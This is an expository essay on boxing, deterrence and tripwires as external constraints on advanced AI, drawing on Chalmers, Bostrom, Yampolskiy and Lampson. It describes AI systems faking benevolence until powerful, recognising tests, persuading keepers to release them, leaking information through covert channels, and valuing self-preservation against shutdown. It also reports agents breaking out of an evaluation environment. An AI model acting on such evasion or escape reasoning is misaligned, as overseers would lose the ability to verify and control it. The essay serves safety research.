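# Confinement, Deterrence and Tripwires as External Constraints on Advanced AI

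## What an external constraint is and why one might be wanted

An external constraint on an artificial intelligence (AI) limits the system's relation to the outside world. It may restrict the channels through which information or influence passes between the system and the outside, attach penalties to the system's acts, or limit the power supply that keeps it running. An internal constraint is built into the AI itself, especially into its values.

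Writers on the risks of advanced AI have proposed three main external constraints. Confinement, or boxing, means running an AI so that it can affect the outside world only through channels its operators have authorised. Deterrence means discouraging the system from a forbidden act by credibly threatening it with a loss. A tripwire is a test that shuts the system down, or halts its work, when it detects a defined sign of danger. None of these changes the system's goals, so developers can use them before anyone knows how to give a machine good values. However, they also leave any bad values in place.

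### Instrumental convergence

Confinement, deterrence and tripwires all respond to a worry about goal-directed systems, meaning systems whose behaviour is well described as choosing actions because they bring about certain outcomes. This definition covers only behaviour, so a chess program meets it when it plays, whether or not it is conscious.

Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that sufficiently capable AI systems will tend to pursue many of the same intermediate goals, even if their final goals have nothing in common. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, suggested the example of a machine whose only goal is to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved conjecture related to how the prime numbers are distributed. More computing power would raise the machine's chance of success, so it has a reason to acquire more, and it is hard to say when it would have enough. It could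 not succeed if its operators switched it off, so it also has a reason to stay on. Neither reason depends on ill will toward anyone, and both would apply to a machine with almost any other open-ended goal.

In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), a survey of proposed safeguards, Sotala and Yampolskiy make the same argument in economic terms. Extra resources help with nearly any set of goals, and self-preservation makes an agent more likely to be able to keep pursuing its goals. They conclude that indifference to human survival could be enough to make a powerful system dangerous. A system can therefore be misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with those of the people responsible for it, even if nobody gave it a hostile aim.

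The argument identifies only a reason for action, and a system may have other reasons that outweigh it, such as a strong final preference for staying within its instructions. The argument is also much weaker for a small task with a clear end than for an unbounded one. But it no longer rests on thought experiments alone. After OpenAI's agents broke out of an evaluation environment in 2026, Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, judged that many of their actions served general-purpose ends of this kind.

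In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) treats the question of whether greater intelligence would bring better goals as a dispute between Hume and Kant. On Hume's view, a system can be perfectly rational and have any values. On Kant's view, a fully rational being is also fully moral, so an intelligence explosion might bring a morality explosion, provided that rationality increases with intelligence. Chalmers leans towards Hume but does not claim to be certain. If Kant's view were right in this strong form, the case for external constraints on the most intelligent machines would be weak, but few people would want to rely on its being right.

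### Two ways of dividing the safeguards

The terms "internal" and "external" come from the same paper. Chalmers calls a constraint internal if it concerns the internal structure of an AI, and external if it concerns the relations between the AI and us. He also uses "AI+" for any AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for any AI at least as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse.

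Nick Bostrom, also a philosopher, made a similar distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* between motivation selection, which shapes what an AI wants to do, and capability control, which limits what it can do. Under capability control he lists boxing, incentive methods, tripwires and stunting, which means limiting the system's own abilities. He adds that developers must have their methods in place before a system reaches superintelligence. According to *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), a commentary on the book, capability control is supposed to limit an AI whatever its motivations turn out to be.

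The two divisions are similar but do not match exactly. Bostrom counts stunting as capability control, while Chalmers counts limits on a system's cognitive capacities as internal, since they are part of its design. Incentives are harder to place in Bostrom's division. An AI deterred by a penalty could still perform the act, and its final goals are the same as before. The penalty changes only which act serves those goals. Bostrom describes incentive methods as placing the system where it has "strongly convergent instrumental reasons not to engage in harmful behavior", and reasons can only move a system that already cares about something. Unlike a wall, incentives therefore do not hold "whatever the motivations". They are easier to classify under Chalmers's division, because a penalty plainly belongs to the AI's relations with the world.

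Some safeguards are hard to classify under either scheme. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* discusses filters that cancel harmful actions and censors that suppress harmful plans. Programmers would install these in the machine's own software, so by location they are internal. Yet the FAQ calls them constraints "on top of goals" rather than inside them because, as with physical confinement, the machine would have no reason of its own to want them. The oracle, a confined AI that only answers questions, is also hard to classify. Sotala and Yampolskiy put it under internal design and confinement under external constraints, although the same project could easily use both. Whether a safeguard will hold depends less on its location than on whether the system's own goals give it a reason to keep the safeguard in place.

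### What each constraint acts on

A simple model of choice shows how confinement, deterrence and tripwires differ. A goal-directed system rates each available action by its possible outcomes, weighted by their likelihood, and takes the highest-rated one.

Confinement reduces the set of acts available to a system. A system with no network connection cannot send a message over the network, however highly it would rate doing so. Deterrence leaves the available acts unchanged but lowers the system's rating of one of them. A tripwire, considered purely as a mechanism, ends the run when a warning sign appears, without changing the available acts or their ratings.

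Confinement, deterrence and tripwires therefore depend on different things. Confinement requires the people running it to have found every channel out, but they don't need to know the system's goals. Deterrence requires knowing a good deal about those goals, because the system must have something to lose, believe the threat, and give the loss enough weight. A tripwire requires a warning sign that appears while stopping the run can still prevent the harm, and a stopping mechanism that works when needed.

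A published tripwire is hard to place in this division. Suppose developers tell a system that a monitor will end the run if it detects a forbidden act. In this invented example, the act is worth 10 units to the system, as measured by its goal, and the rest of the run is worth 50. If the system acts, it gets the 10 units whether or not it is caught, but it loses the 50 if it is caught. With a 30 per cent chance of detection, acting brings an expected 45 units (10 plus 70 per cent of 50) and refraining brings 50, so the system refrains and the tripwire never fires. With a 10 per cent chance of detection, acting brings an expected 55 units, so the system acts, and the monitor stops it one time in ten.

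One device can therefore both deter the system, because the monitor is announced, and end the run if deterrence fails. A secret monitor with the same detection rate could still end the run, but it would not deter the system unless the system suspected it was there. The division still holds if it classifies the ways safeguards work rather than the devices themselves.

Instrumental convergence helps explain why announcing a tripwire can deter an AI system. Shutdown is a loss under almost any goal, so developers can threaten it without knowing which goal the system has. For the same reason, the system has grounds to prefer that the monitor not work. Publication also makes an untriggered tripwire less informative. If the tripwire was secret, its not being triggered is some evidence that the system never tried the forbidden act, but if it was published, the system may have been harmless or may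 have been deterred by the risk of being caught.

### The case for external limits

Nobody can yet verify an advanced AI's values, which is the main reason to want limits that do not depend on them. Chalmers argues that the difficulty depends on how the system is made. Programmers who write a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes, can set the system's values directly. If the system instead emerges from learning, as today's leading systems do, or from evolution, its makers can influence how it turns out only by choosing its starting state, algorithm and training process. Even good values might not last, because an AI that designs its own successors could make mistakes in passing its values on, or a crisis could leave it no time to get them right.

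Watching how a system behaves helps less than one would expect because, as MIRI notes, weak AIs with many different motivations could do better by faking benevolence until they are powerful. By Bayes's rule, the odds that a system is benign after it passes a test equal the prior odds multiplied by the probability that a benign system would pass, divided by the probability that a misaligned one would. If a misaligned system passes nearly as often as a benign one, the designers learn almost nothing from the test. Testing can still help, since many systems are too weak or too short-sighted to fake benevolence, but a clean record is a poor reason to remove every other safeguard.

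Developers will have to test AI systems anyway, and they need tests that people will survive if the result is bad. Chalmers argues that designers should check even a system they meant to be benign before giving it "unfettered access to our world". He would widen that access in stages, allowing the system limited communication first and a physical body and access to its own code later. His ideal is a virtual world from which nothing leaks, though he thinks this is unattainable for a superintelligence. This argument for confinement assumes only that the makers might be wrong about the AI, not that it is hostile.

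An external constraint may also be wanted because software can do harm before a human supervisor has a chance to react. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden fall in the stock market to which rapid automated trading contributed. The trading systems were much simpler than advanced AI, but an automatic stop is useful in such a case even if the system has no plans.

An external constraint also adds a second layer of protection in case a system is misaligned. The probability of disaster is roughly the probability that the system is misaligned, multiplied by the probability that the constraint fails given that the system is misaligned. If the first is one in ten and the second one in five, the product is one in fifty. These figures are again invented, and the second is easy to get wrong because it applies only to misaligned systems. A benign system doesn't try to defeat the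 constraint, so years of running benign systems without incident provide little evidence of how well it would hold against a misaligned one. The second figure also rises with the system's abilities, so the extra layer adds least protection against the most capable systems, where people would most like to rely on it.

Even a limit that eventually fails may give people more time. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* lists confinement among the most promising proposals for the medium term, but for the long term it favours value learning and human-like architectures, which are both internal constraints. *Superintelligence 13*, the notes of a reading group on Bostrom's book, is more critical of external constraints. It argues that boxing, stunting and tripwires seem only to stall a superintelligence, and that someone less careful can meanwhile build an unconstrained one. The notes compare the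 effect to slowing down AI research, but acknowledge that this may be too pessimistic.

Competition makes the problem worse. Chalmers notes that constraints can slow the path to AI+ or reduce its impact, so developers under financial, intellectual or military pressure will be inclined to ignore them. He largely sets this practical question aside, which is a serious gap in the general case because confinement protects people only if developers use it.

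### From Turing to 2012

In a 1951 BBC radio talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Alan Turing said that people might keep thinking machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, but that humans, as a species, ought to feel humbled all the same. In a lecture from the same year, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, he said he expected machines to take control at some stage.

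The statistician I. J. Good (1962) wanted there eventually to be only one of what he called "futuristic oracles", under the control of the United Nations, because several machines might come into conflict. Three years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he described an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever better machines. He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that humanity need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

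According to a Gizmodo article, people who quote this sentence often leave out the proviso. Chalmers and MIRI's FAQ both end the quotation just before it. The omission matters because Good was proposing to get the method of control from the machine itself. His external control would depend on an internal property, docility, and a machine without that property could not be trusted to advise us on how to restrain it.

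The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge called confinement intrinsically impractical in a 1993 essay. Chalmers's 2010 paper has a section on external constraints. In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon grouped confinement, deterrence and tripwires together and objected that such measures pit human intelligence against superhuman intelligence.

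## Chalmers on confining AI to a virtual world

Chalmers presented his scheme for confining AI at the Singularity Summit, a conference on machines that might surpass human intelligence, in October 2009. He published it the next year as section 7 of *The Singularity*. He calls the ideal version a "leakproof singularity". People would create AI inside a simulated world from which nothing can leak out, let it develop into AI+ and perhaps AI++, and only then decide whether to give it access to the outside world.

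The talk explains more clearly than the paper why Chalmers wanted a whole simulated world, when a computer with no network connection might seem enough. Wood (2009) reports in *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation* that Chalmers compared direct programming, brain emulation, learning and simulated evolution as routes to ever greater intelligence, and said he thought evolution was the most likely to succeed. Evolution needs an environment, and a simulated one would both produce the intelligence and confine it.

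In a hostile account of the talk for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci accused Chalmers of conflating natural selection, artificial selection, physical evolution and virtual evolution. The difference between natural and artificial selection matters for safety. Chalmers concedes in the paper that if a simulated world favours whatever reproduces best, the systems that win out are not especially likely to defer to another species. If the people running the simulation choose which systems survive, they can favour good conduct, but only by selecting for what looks good to them.

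### The case for a simulated world

The published argument concerns non-human AI, meaning systems that are neither copies nor enhancements of human minds. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers should verify that an AI is benign before giving it free access to our world.
2. To verify this, they have to run the system and examine it.
3. Running it in a physical body, in the environment that people live in, is especially risky.
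4. A system in a simulated world can act freely there without acting directly on ours, and people can still observe it.
5. Designers should therefore create the first AI and AI+ systems in simulated worlds, and widen their access only if they turn out to be benign.

Chalmers gives two reasons for thinking embodied systems are riskier than virtual ones. They may compete with people for space, energy and other physical resources, and they can physically harm people. He allows that designers could limit a robot's strength and its need for resources, but he would prefer not to share an environment with it at all. The contrast between embodied and virtual systems leaves out a common case. A program on an ordinary server with an internet connection has no body and no simulated world, but it can still affect people through the network. The safety of Chalmers's scheme comes more from closing the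 AI's channels to the outside world than from its lack of a body, and he does treat internet access as something its keepers would grant later.

A simulated world also improves on ordinary testing. The keepers can place a system in many environments, including ones where it appears to have power nobody would give it in reality, and study its internal processing as well as its behaviour. However, the results are most informative if the system believes its surroundings are real, and so has no reason to fake benevolence.

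### Why the ideal is out of reach

Chalmers then argues that a truly leakproof world is impossible, or at least pointless. To be useful or interesting, an AI must have some effect on people, and they must at least be able to observe it. Once they observe it, information has left the simulated world and affected them.

The keepers will presumably have a way to let the system out, since many of the benefits of AI+ depend on giving it access to the internet or to physical equipment. A system in conversation with its keepers could tell them about the diseases it would cure and the lives it would save. An AI++ could work out from human psychology what to say to get released. Chalmers cites Eliezer Yudkowsky's AI-box experiments, in which one person plays the AI and tries to persuade another to release it. He thinks an AI++ that had read human texts could get out without conversation, by modeling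 its observers and behaving in whatever way would lead them to release it.

The keepers must therefore stop information from leaking in as well as out. Wood quotes the talk: "The key to controllable singularity is preventing information from leaking in". Some information gets in anyway, because people design the simulated world and its inhabitants can draw inferences from the design. Chalmers advises minimising quirks and any hint that the world has a designer. He jokingly imagines an "unintelligent design" movement among the inhabitants, who would search their world for flaws that reveal its creators' weaknesses. Even without such evidence, an AI++ might plan for the possibility that designers of various sorts exist. He concludes that a superintelligence in a virtual world will almost certainly get out if it wants to.

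Observation lets some information out almost by definition, but the argument also requires that this information be enough for the system to win release. That is a much larger claim, and its plausibility depends on how much gets out. Suppose the keepers learn the answer to one yes-or-no question a day. After a year they have received 365 bits, about as much as 46 characters of text at eight bits each. It isn't obvious that any intelligence could persuade them to release it in 46 characters, but they could hardly establish that it was benign from so little, either. The keepers have to limit what they see to stay safe, even though they need a wide view of the system to verify it, and this conflict is a more serious problem for the scheme than the leak itself.

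The step from design quirks to escape is also weaker than it looks, because inferring that there are designers is a long way from knowing what would persuade them. Chalmers's *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024) describes a "pure thinker", a being that can think but has never had senses. Chalmers holds that it could still think that something causes its thoughts and, if it could introspect, might even develop a small science of its own thinking. This supports his earlier claim that closing every input does not prevent inferences about an outside world. But he also holds that a pure thinker's ideas about that world would be mostly structural and would not pick out particular people or things.

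### The maxims and their costs

Although he gives up on the ideal, Chalmers still recommends virtual worlds for early AI and AI+. He expects at least an initial period in which people could observe the systems without giving them control over our world. The method is not foolproof, but he considers it almost certainly safer than building them in physical bodies.

Chalmers sums up his advice on internal and external constraints in seven maxims. He recommends developing human-based AI first, if possible, by emulating or enhancing human brains, and otherwise giving AI human-friendly values. The first AIs should place a negative value on creating successors. Developers should also go slow, create AI in virtual worlds, allow no red pills, and minimise input. In the film *The Matrix*, taking a red pill lets a person leave a simulated world. Chalmers's maxim means that the laws of the simulated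 world should not let any action taken inside it lead out.

In Wood's account of the talk, the last of these maxims was "no external input". In the published version, Chalmers asks only for as little external input as possible, which fits his admission that the design itself is a form of input.

Going slow means studying one generation of systems before allowing it to produce the next. Chalmers suggests that the time to decide may come when the systems begin to design others as intelligent as themselves. His earlier maxim about successors would help, since it gives the first systems their own reason not to hurry. The scheme therefore relies partly on an internal constraint to give the keepers time to use the external one.

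Chalmers's preference for human-based AI fits less well with his rule of minimising input. An emulated human brain would already have a lifetime's knowledge of human psychology, which a virtual world could not keep from it. Chalmers can accept this because he expects emulations to share our basic values, so keeping them ignorant of human beings matters less as a safeguard. The rule on input is meant for the fallback case, in which the system's values are unfamiliar.

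Simulating an entire physical world would also take enormous processing power, and simulating a brain down to its microphysics would take far more than other forms of AI. A system inside a virtual world can run only as fast as the underlying computer allows, so any self-improvement soon meets a limit.

Chalmers offers a design that needs less computation, in which one process simulates a world with simple physics and separate processes run the minds of its inhabitants. Many virtual worlds already work this way. Inhabitants who examined their own bodies would find no brains, and would probably conclude that mind and matter are separate substances, as Descartes did. They would also find it harder to improve themselves, because the processes running their minds would be outside the world they could study. The designers could give them special access to those processes. Without it, the inhabitants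 might build computers within their world and develop AI on those, but the limits on speed and capacity would then return.

Chalmers thinks slow growth may not be bad, since it leaves time to examine early systems before any intelligence explosion. This is right for a single project, but less convincing when projects compete. In his 2012 reply to a symposium on the paper, he considers Ben Goertzel's proposal for an "AI Nanny", an AI+ that would prevent anyone from building further AI+ until people understood the risks. He objects that a nanny is much harder to build than an ordinary system of the same intelligence, so by the time one exists at a given level, an ordinary system will exist at the next. By the same reasoning, a group that builds a virtual world and stops to study each generation would fall behind its competitors.

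### Systems that learn from human text

Developers of today's leading systems do not follow the maxim on input. When Chalmers warned about an AI++ with access to human texts, he treated that access as something its keepers might withhold. Developers now train large language models, the systems behind current chatbots, on a vast body of human writing before anyone tests them, because most of the models' abilities come from that writing. They then have the finished models converse with people.

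The rule seemed less restrictive in 2009, when Chalmers favored simulated evolution as the route to AI, because a population evolving in its own world does not need a library. Even then, gwern, a commenter on Wood's report, doubted that such a world could stay closed to outside input. He expected that any virtual world able to grow an AI would need constant data and intervention from its operators, as much simpler computer systems already do.

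Text-trained models fall between the two cases that Chalmers treats separately. They know a lot about people, as an emulated brain would, but they are not copies of anyone, so nobody can assume that they share a person's basic values. Learning from human writing may give them some human values as well as information. But a system can describe a value accurately without acting on it, so its ability to discuss human values is weak evidence that it shares them.

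Confinement after training cannot make up for this. Operators can disconnect a model from the network more easily than they can remove what it has learned about the people who will be watching it. A model trained on text from the web may well have learned about the method of testing too, since Chalmers has posted his paper on his website and discussions of AI risk often describe simulated test worlds. It could then recognise such a test.

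Despite this, Chalmers's recommendation for early systems still stands. The claim that knowledge of human psychology leads to release was about AI++, and a weaker system may know a lot about people without being able to do much with that knowledge. A restricted environment can still prevent many kinds of harm while developers study such a system. But Chalmers hoped for a period in which capable systems would know little about us. A model trained on human text may acquire much of that knowledge before other abilities, so the period in which developers can watch it with reasonable safety may be shorter than he expected.

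### Heylighen's objection

If designers kept human information out, they might not get a capable system. Francis Heylighen, a cybernetics researcher, raised this objection in *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out*, his contribution to the 2012 symposium. He argues that intelligence depends on rich, constant interaction between a body and its surroundings, through both perception and action. A program sealed inside a computer lacks that interaction, so he concludes that it could not become superintelligent. He expects superhuman intelligence to emerge, if anywhere, from networks of people and machines.

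If he is right, a sealed AI is safe only because it is weak. Making a confined system useful would then require giving it contact with the world, which Chalmers's maxims are meant to restrict.

Chalmers replies that if embodiment and culture are crucial to intelligence, designers could provide them by giving an AI a robotic body and surrounding it with other intelligent systems, or by simulating a mind together with its physical and cultural environment. Heylighen also suggested that a lack of values might slow an intelligence explosion until it levelled off. Chalmers answers that the only reason Heylighen gives is that values require a rich environment, so the worry does not apply to an AI that has one.

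This is a fair answer to Chalmers's question of whether an intelligence explosion could happen, but it helps less with the leakproof world. A robot living among us is embodied in the way he tells designers to avoid. A simulated environment keeps the system confined, but if designers copy its culture from human culture, they give the system a detailed picture of themselves. They could instead let a simulated population develop its own culture, which might satisfy both Heylighen and the maxims but would take a huge amount of computing power. In his reply to another critic, Arkady Plotnitsky, Chalmers roughly allows the rest of this century for simulating brain cells and their connections, a second century for the remaining structure of the brain, and a third for embodiment and environment. He admits that these are seat-of-the-pants estimates.

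In his 2024 paper, Chalmers rejects the idea that all thought requires senses or a body. He accepts that some human thinking depends on them, as the concept of red presumably depends on seeing red, but he finds no good argument that arithmetic, logic or scientific theorising must depend on them. He argues that a being whose only contact with the world was through language could learn scientific laws and history from testimony, and could think about Barack Obama or water. He points out that the text-only version of OpenAI's language model GPT-4 typically did about as well on standardised tests as the version that also processed images.

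These results count against a strong form of Heylighen's view, on which no system without a body could reach high intelligence. But they do not show that a system could reach it while sealed off from information about the world. Chalmers himself says that language provides a causal link to the world, since people's use of the word "Obama" goes back in part to Obama. A follower of Heylighen could reply that a language model does depend on bodily experience, namely that of the people who wrote its training text. On either account, the model became capable because it received a great deal of information. The pure thinker, which receives none, can do mathematics and speculate about what causes its thoughts. A box that keeps human information out may therefore suit a machine that proves theorems, but not one meant to advise on medicine or politics, which needs to know about people.

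### Watching, and deciding on release

In the symposium, Jesse Prinz argues that we are probably simulated ourselves, and that our creators are likely to destroy us before we can build an AI++ that threatens them. Chalmers answers that most simulations will probably run unobserved. Superintelligent beings might run millions of them at once and collect statistics at the end. Such simulations would pose little danger to their creators, because the greatest danger of leakage comes from observation.

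As a compromise, human keepers could let a simulated world run unwatched and read only a summary, which would give the inhabitants far fewer chances to influence them. But the keepers set up the simulation to find out whether its inhabitants are benign, and a summary might omit what they most need to know.

Marcus Hutter, another contributor, doubted that outsiders could follow an intelligence explosion at all. Chalmers is somewhat more hopeful that it would have visible effects, but agrees that outsiders are unlikely to observe the whole process. Monitoring is therefore most useful early on and is likely to fail as the process accelerates. The maxim to go slow is essential to the scheme because the keepers cannot verify the results if development moves too fast for them to follow.

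In the reply, Chalmers also considers whether the keepers should release an AI that they have reason to believe is benign. Roman Yampolskiy, who treats confinement as a computer security problem, held that they never should. Chalmers is not sure he agrees. He argues that someone will probably produce an unconfined AI+ sooner or later, and that it would presumably be better if the first one were benign. This makes confinement a temporary stage, and its value depends on how good the tests are. If the keepers cannot use the tests to distinguish a benign system from a misaligned one that is waiting to be released, they cannot safely act on his argument for release.

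### The moral objection to confinement and shutdown

Permanent confinement also raises a moral problem if the system has experiences and interests of its own. In the 2010 paper, Chalmers says keepers who find a system undesirable may leave it in isolation. But he thinks switching off the whole simulation may be unacceptable, because it would be "a form of genocide" if its inhabitants are conscious. He suggests slowing the simulation's clock and working on other systems in other virtual worlds in the meantime.

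Martin Budden, a reader of Wood's report, had objected to the talk on moral grounds the year before. He found caging an intelligence repugnant, "no matter how gilded the cage", and was appalled by a suggestion, which he attributed to Chalmers, that people would terminate undesirable intelligences. He also warned that an AI raised in a virtual world would probably see people as its jailers, while one that grew up in contact with them might regard them with some affection, as rather dim parents. Wood replied that the unease would apply to every way of creating advanced AI, and took it as a reason to reflect more on such programs, not to end them.

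Budden's remark about jailers is a claim about safety, and it assumes that the system would feel resentment much as a person would. The moral objection assumes only that the system might be capable of being harmed, which intelligence alone does not establish. Chalmers's remark about genocide therefore depends on whether the system is conscious. He favours functionalism, on which a system with the right causal organisation is conscious whatever it is made of. Biological theories of consciousness, with which he says John Searle and Ned Block sympathise, would rule out consciousness in any computer program. No instrument can settle the question, so the keepers might have to decide whether to shut the system down without knowing whether doing so would kill conscious beings.

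Keepers who slow a simulation far enough would, for practical purposes, have stopped its inhabitants, though they would still exist. If a world that normally keeps pace with ours ran at one millionth of that speed, its inhabitants would live through about half a minute in one of our years. Slowing is still gentler than most forms of imprisonment, because the inhabitants need not notice anything if every process in the simulation slows by the same factor.

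The moral difference between slowing a simulation and stopping it therefore seems to depend on whether anyone will ever speed it up or start it again. A keeper who saves a simulation's complete state and intends to resume it is doing something more like suspending its inhabitants than killing them. Deleting the saved state is much closer to what Chalmers had in mind. Keepers can respect this distinction with modest resources, because storing a system takes far fewer resources than running it, and a saved system cannot do anything while nobody is running it.

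Philosophers have since studied the conflict between protecting people from AI and protecting AI from people as a subject in its own right. MINT Lab's *AI Welfare*, a review of recent work, credits Long, Sebo and Sims (2025) with identifying a structural tension between AI safety and AI welfare, and calls this the literature's sharpest conceptual contribution. Chalmers's virtual world is a clear example of this tension, because it restricts its inhabitants' freedom, keeps them under surveillance, and deceives them about where they are. Doing any of these things to human beings without their consent would require a strong justification. The deception is hard to remove because the scheme works best when the inhabitants do not suspect that anyone is confining them.

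In *AI Welfare Risks*, Moret (2025) argues that near-future AI systems may have welfare and that restricting their behaviour could harm them, as could reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding some of its behaviour. He describes the resulting tension with AI safety as partial. If he is right, confinement can harm a system even if nobody shuts it down. The severity of the harm would depend on what the system wants. A system with no interest in the outside world may lose little by being confined to a simulation, but confinement could deeply frustrate a system with plans for our world.

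Developers could avoid the problem by not creating systems that can be wronged. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) calls this the most obvious way out of a closely related conflict, between aligning AI systems and treating them ethically, but warns that it may be unrealistic and perhaps available only briefly. Uncertainty about consciousness also makes it hard to know whether a developer has avoided creating such systems. MINT Lab cites estimates of at least a 4.5 per cent probability that conscious AI existed in 2025, and 50 per cent that it will by 2050. Even low probabilities can matter when a developer runs very many copies of a system, though these estimates deserve little weight because the question is so unsettled.

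Carl Shulman, who has written on the risks of advanced AI, questions how much AI welfare and AI safety conflict. The forum post *How do AI welfare and AI safety interact?* reports his argument that an AI takeover could be even worse for the welfare of AI systems. A misaligned system that took control would not necessarily care about other AIs any more than about people, so some confinement might protect both. This is a good reason to accept temporary restrictions on a system whose values nobody has yet been able to check. It is a much weaker reason to keep a conscious system confined after it has passed every test its keepers can devise, or to delete it when they could store it.

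## Yampolskiy on confinement as a computer security problem

Computer scientists were trying to confine untrusted programs long before anyone proposed confining AI. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who lets another party's program, the service, work on confidential data. Existing methods could keep the service away from the customer's other files, but it was difficult to stop the service from passing on the data it had properly received, especially to its own owner. Lampson added that such leaks are hard to notice because they generally leave no trace, unlike poor work, which leaves wrong outputs for the customer to complain about.

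Yampolskiy argued in *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011), written for the 2012 symposium on Chalmers, that a similar problem arises for AI. He defines the AI confinement problem as holding an AI in a restricted environment so that no information passes between it and the outside, by any channel, without permission from the authority in charge. An AI escapes if it breaks this rule, even by sending one unauthorised message without leaving its machine. If it persuades its keepers to release it, it has arguably not escaped, because they gave permission.

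The two problems differ in who receives the program's messages. In Lampson's case, the service's owner is an accomplice on the outside who can agree on a code with the program in advance. A confined AI may have no accomplice, and a hidden message that nobody can decode does little harm. The AI's most obvious readers are its keepers, who read its output through a channel they set up themselves. Techniques for blocking secret messages do little to stop an open message from misleading the keepers. They matter more if other AI systems outside the box could act as accomplices.

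### Authorised and covert channels

An authorised channel is one the keepers provide on purpose, such as a screen that displays the system's answers. A covert channel carries information although nobody designed it to. Lampson's example is a running program's effect on the workload of a shared computer. He classified storage maintained by the operating system separately, but security researchers now generally count it as a covert channel.

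An authorised channel can also carry an unauthorised message. For instance, the owner of the service has to receive a bill, and the service could encode a few bits of the customer's data in the amount. Keepers know this channel exists, so they can limit the leak by restricting what may pass through it. But they have to find a covert channel before they can do anything about it, and Lampson wrote that in systems of even moderate complexity "there is not likely to be any rigorous way of identifying every channel".

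He considered total isolation, which forbids a confined program to call any other program, but rejected it as impractical because even routine requests to the operating system can leak information. His alternative allows a confined program to call other programs if they are also confined or if the customer trusts them. The customer then determines everything that goes into the remaining channels, including the amount of the bill, and the operating system enforces these choices, if necessary by slowing the program down. If this takes too many resources, a customer who can accept some leakage may instead limit how much information the covert channels can carry. With a suitable code, however, any nonzero signal can still carry information reliably, though perhaps very slowly.

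Lampson also required a confined program to keep no memory from one call to the next, so that it could not collect data and deliver it later. Keepers of an AI could do something similar by restoring it to the same saved state before each session, but this would make it less useful for long projects because it would forget all earlier work. Lampson observed that confinement is imposed on a program when it runs and is not an intrinsic property of the program, which makes it an external constraint in Chalmers's sense.

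### Physical and software confinement

Physical confinement puts a system on isolated hardware with no network connection, on guarded premises. Software confinement runs it inside a layer of other software, often on an ordinary computer. That layer may be a virtual machine, a program that imitates a whole computer so that whatever runs inside interacts only with the imitation. It may also be a set of operating system permissions that limit which files and connections a program can use.

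Keepers who rely on physical confinement don't need to trust the software on the machine, but they do assume that they know every way the hardware affects its surroundings, and that the people and objects going in and out carry nothing they shouldn't. Neither assumption is easy to check. As Yampolskiy notes in a later essay, *The AI containment problem*, the designers of a confinement system do not anticipate its covert channels. An inspection that finds none may therefore have missed channels the inspectors didn't think to look for.

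Software confinement is cheaper and easier to repeat, because keepers can create and delete virtual machines in moments. It relies on the confining layer having no exploitable errors, the hardware behaving as described, and everything being configured correctly. Lampson accepted that the customer must trust the operating system and that a trustworthy one is hard to write. Even a flawless virtual machine gives little protection if its operators have mistakenly left it connected to the internet.

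Running a virtual machine on an isolated computer combines the two methods, so that a software error does not immediately open a route to the outside. Both layers still depend on the people who run them. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) proposed guidelines for software containers meant to guard against information leaks, cyberattacks from inside the container, and social engineering (manipulating people into granting access or information).

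### Safe questions

Walls and permissions do not protect people from what a system tells them through an authorised channel. Yampolskiy warns that open-ended questions create opportunities for social engineering, so his protocol restricts the possible answers and allows only "safe questions", which a human could answer without the system's help.

Yampolskiy gives the example of a scientist who has two candidate cures for cancer, with no reason to favour either, and asks the AI which to test first. Testing each would take about three years without the AI's help. The answer takes a single bit, which leaves little room for a hidden message, and if it is wrong, humanity still gets the cure three years later. A group of experts would review such questions beforehand. Yampolskiy would also leave all supervision and maintenance to unintelligent programs that cannot release the system. He believes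 the protocol, if implemented correctly, would prevent information leaks even if the AI had read a full description of it.

Yampolskiy is slightly too optimistic when he says that the AI's help can only speed up the scientist's work and cannot change the outcome. A scientist who tosses a coin loses three years half the time, or a year and a half on average. A truthful AI saves that year and a half. A hostile AI that knows the right answer can give the wrong one every time, so the scientist loses an extra year and a half on average. Asking the question is still fairly safe, because the loss cannot exceed the three years that the scientist was already prepared to risk.

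More seriously, the rule excludes many of the questions people would most want to ask. It allows a question that researchers could settle by themselves in three years but forbids questions beyond human ability, which are a large part of the reason for building a superintelligence. Experts who check questions one at a time may also miss problems with the combined answers, since choices that are acceptable individually can be unacceptable together.

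Yampolskiy offered the protocol as a temporary measure. In the paper's abstract, he claims only that a more secure environment "might delay" harmful effects while people benefit from the superintelligence. In *The AI containment problem*, he calls long-term, secure confinement unlikely and hopes the protocol will give researchers "a little more time" to find a permanent solution. The protocol's value therefore depends on whether a permanent solution exists and whether researchers use the delay to look for it.

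### How much twenty answers can carry

Suppose the keepers ask a system twenty questions and let it answer only yes or no. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sequences of answers, so the system can convey at most 20 bits of information, however intelligent it is. It conveys less if the keepers could have predicted some of the answers.

This limit protects against some dangers. A one-megabyte program contains eight million bits, so at twenty answers a day a system would need 400,000 days, or about 1,095 years, to send it. The system also could not deliver a long argument or a blueprint that its readers do not understand.

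The calculation assumes that the yes-or-no answers are the system's entire output. If the system can also decline to answer, each question has three outcomes, and the number of possible transcripts rises to 3²⁰, or almost 3.5 billion, which is equivalent to about 31.7 bits. If the keepers can also see in which minute of an hour each answer arrives, the timing could carry nearly six more bits per answer, several times as much as the answer itself. Following Lampson's remedy, the keepers should control the timing themselves, for instance by releasing every answer at a fixed hour.

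A narrow channel limits how many different messages the system can send, but it doesn't limit the harm a message can cause, which depends on what people do when they receive it. Suppose that one of the twenty questions is whether a dam will hold through the winter without repairs, and that the engineers will act on the answer. A false yes is only one bit, but it could lead to a dam failure that floods a town.

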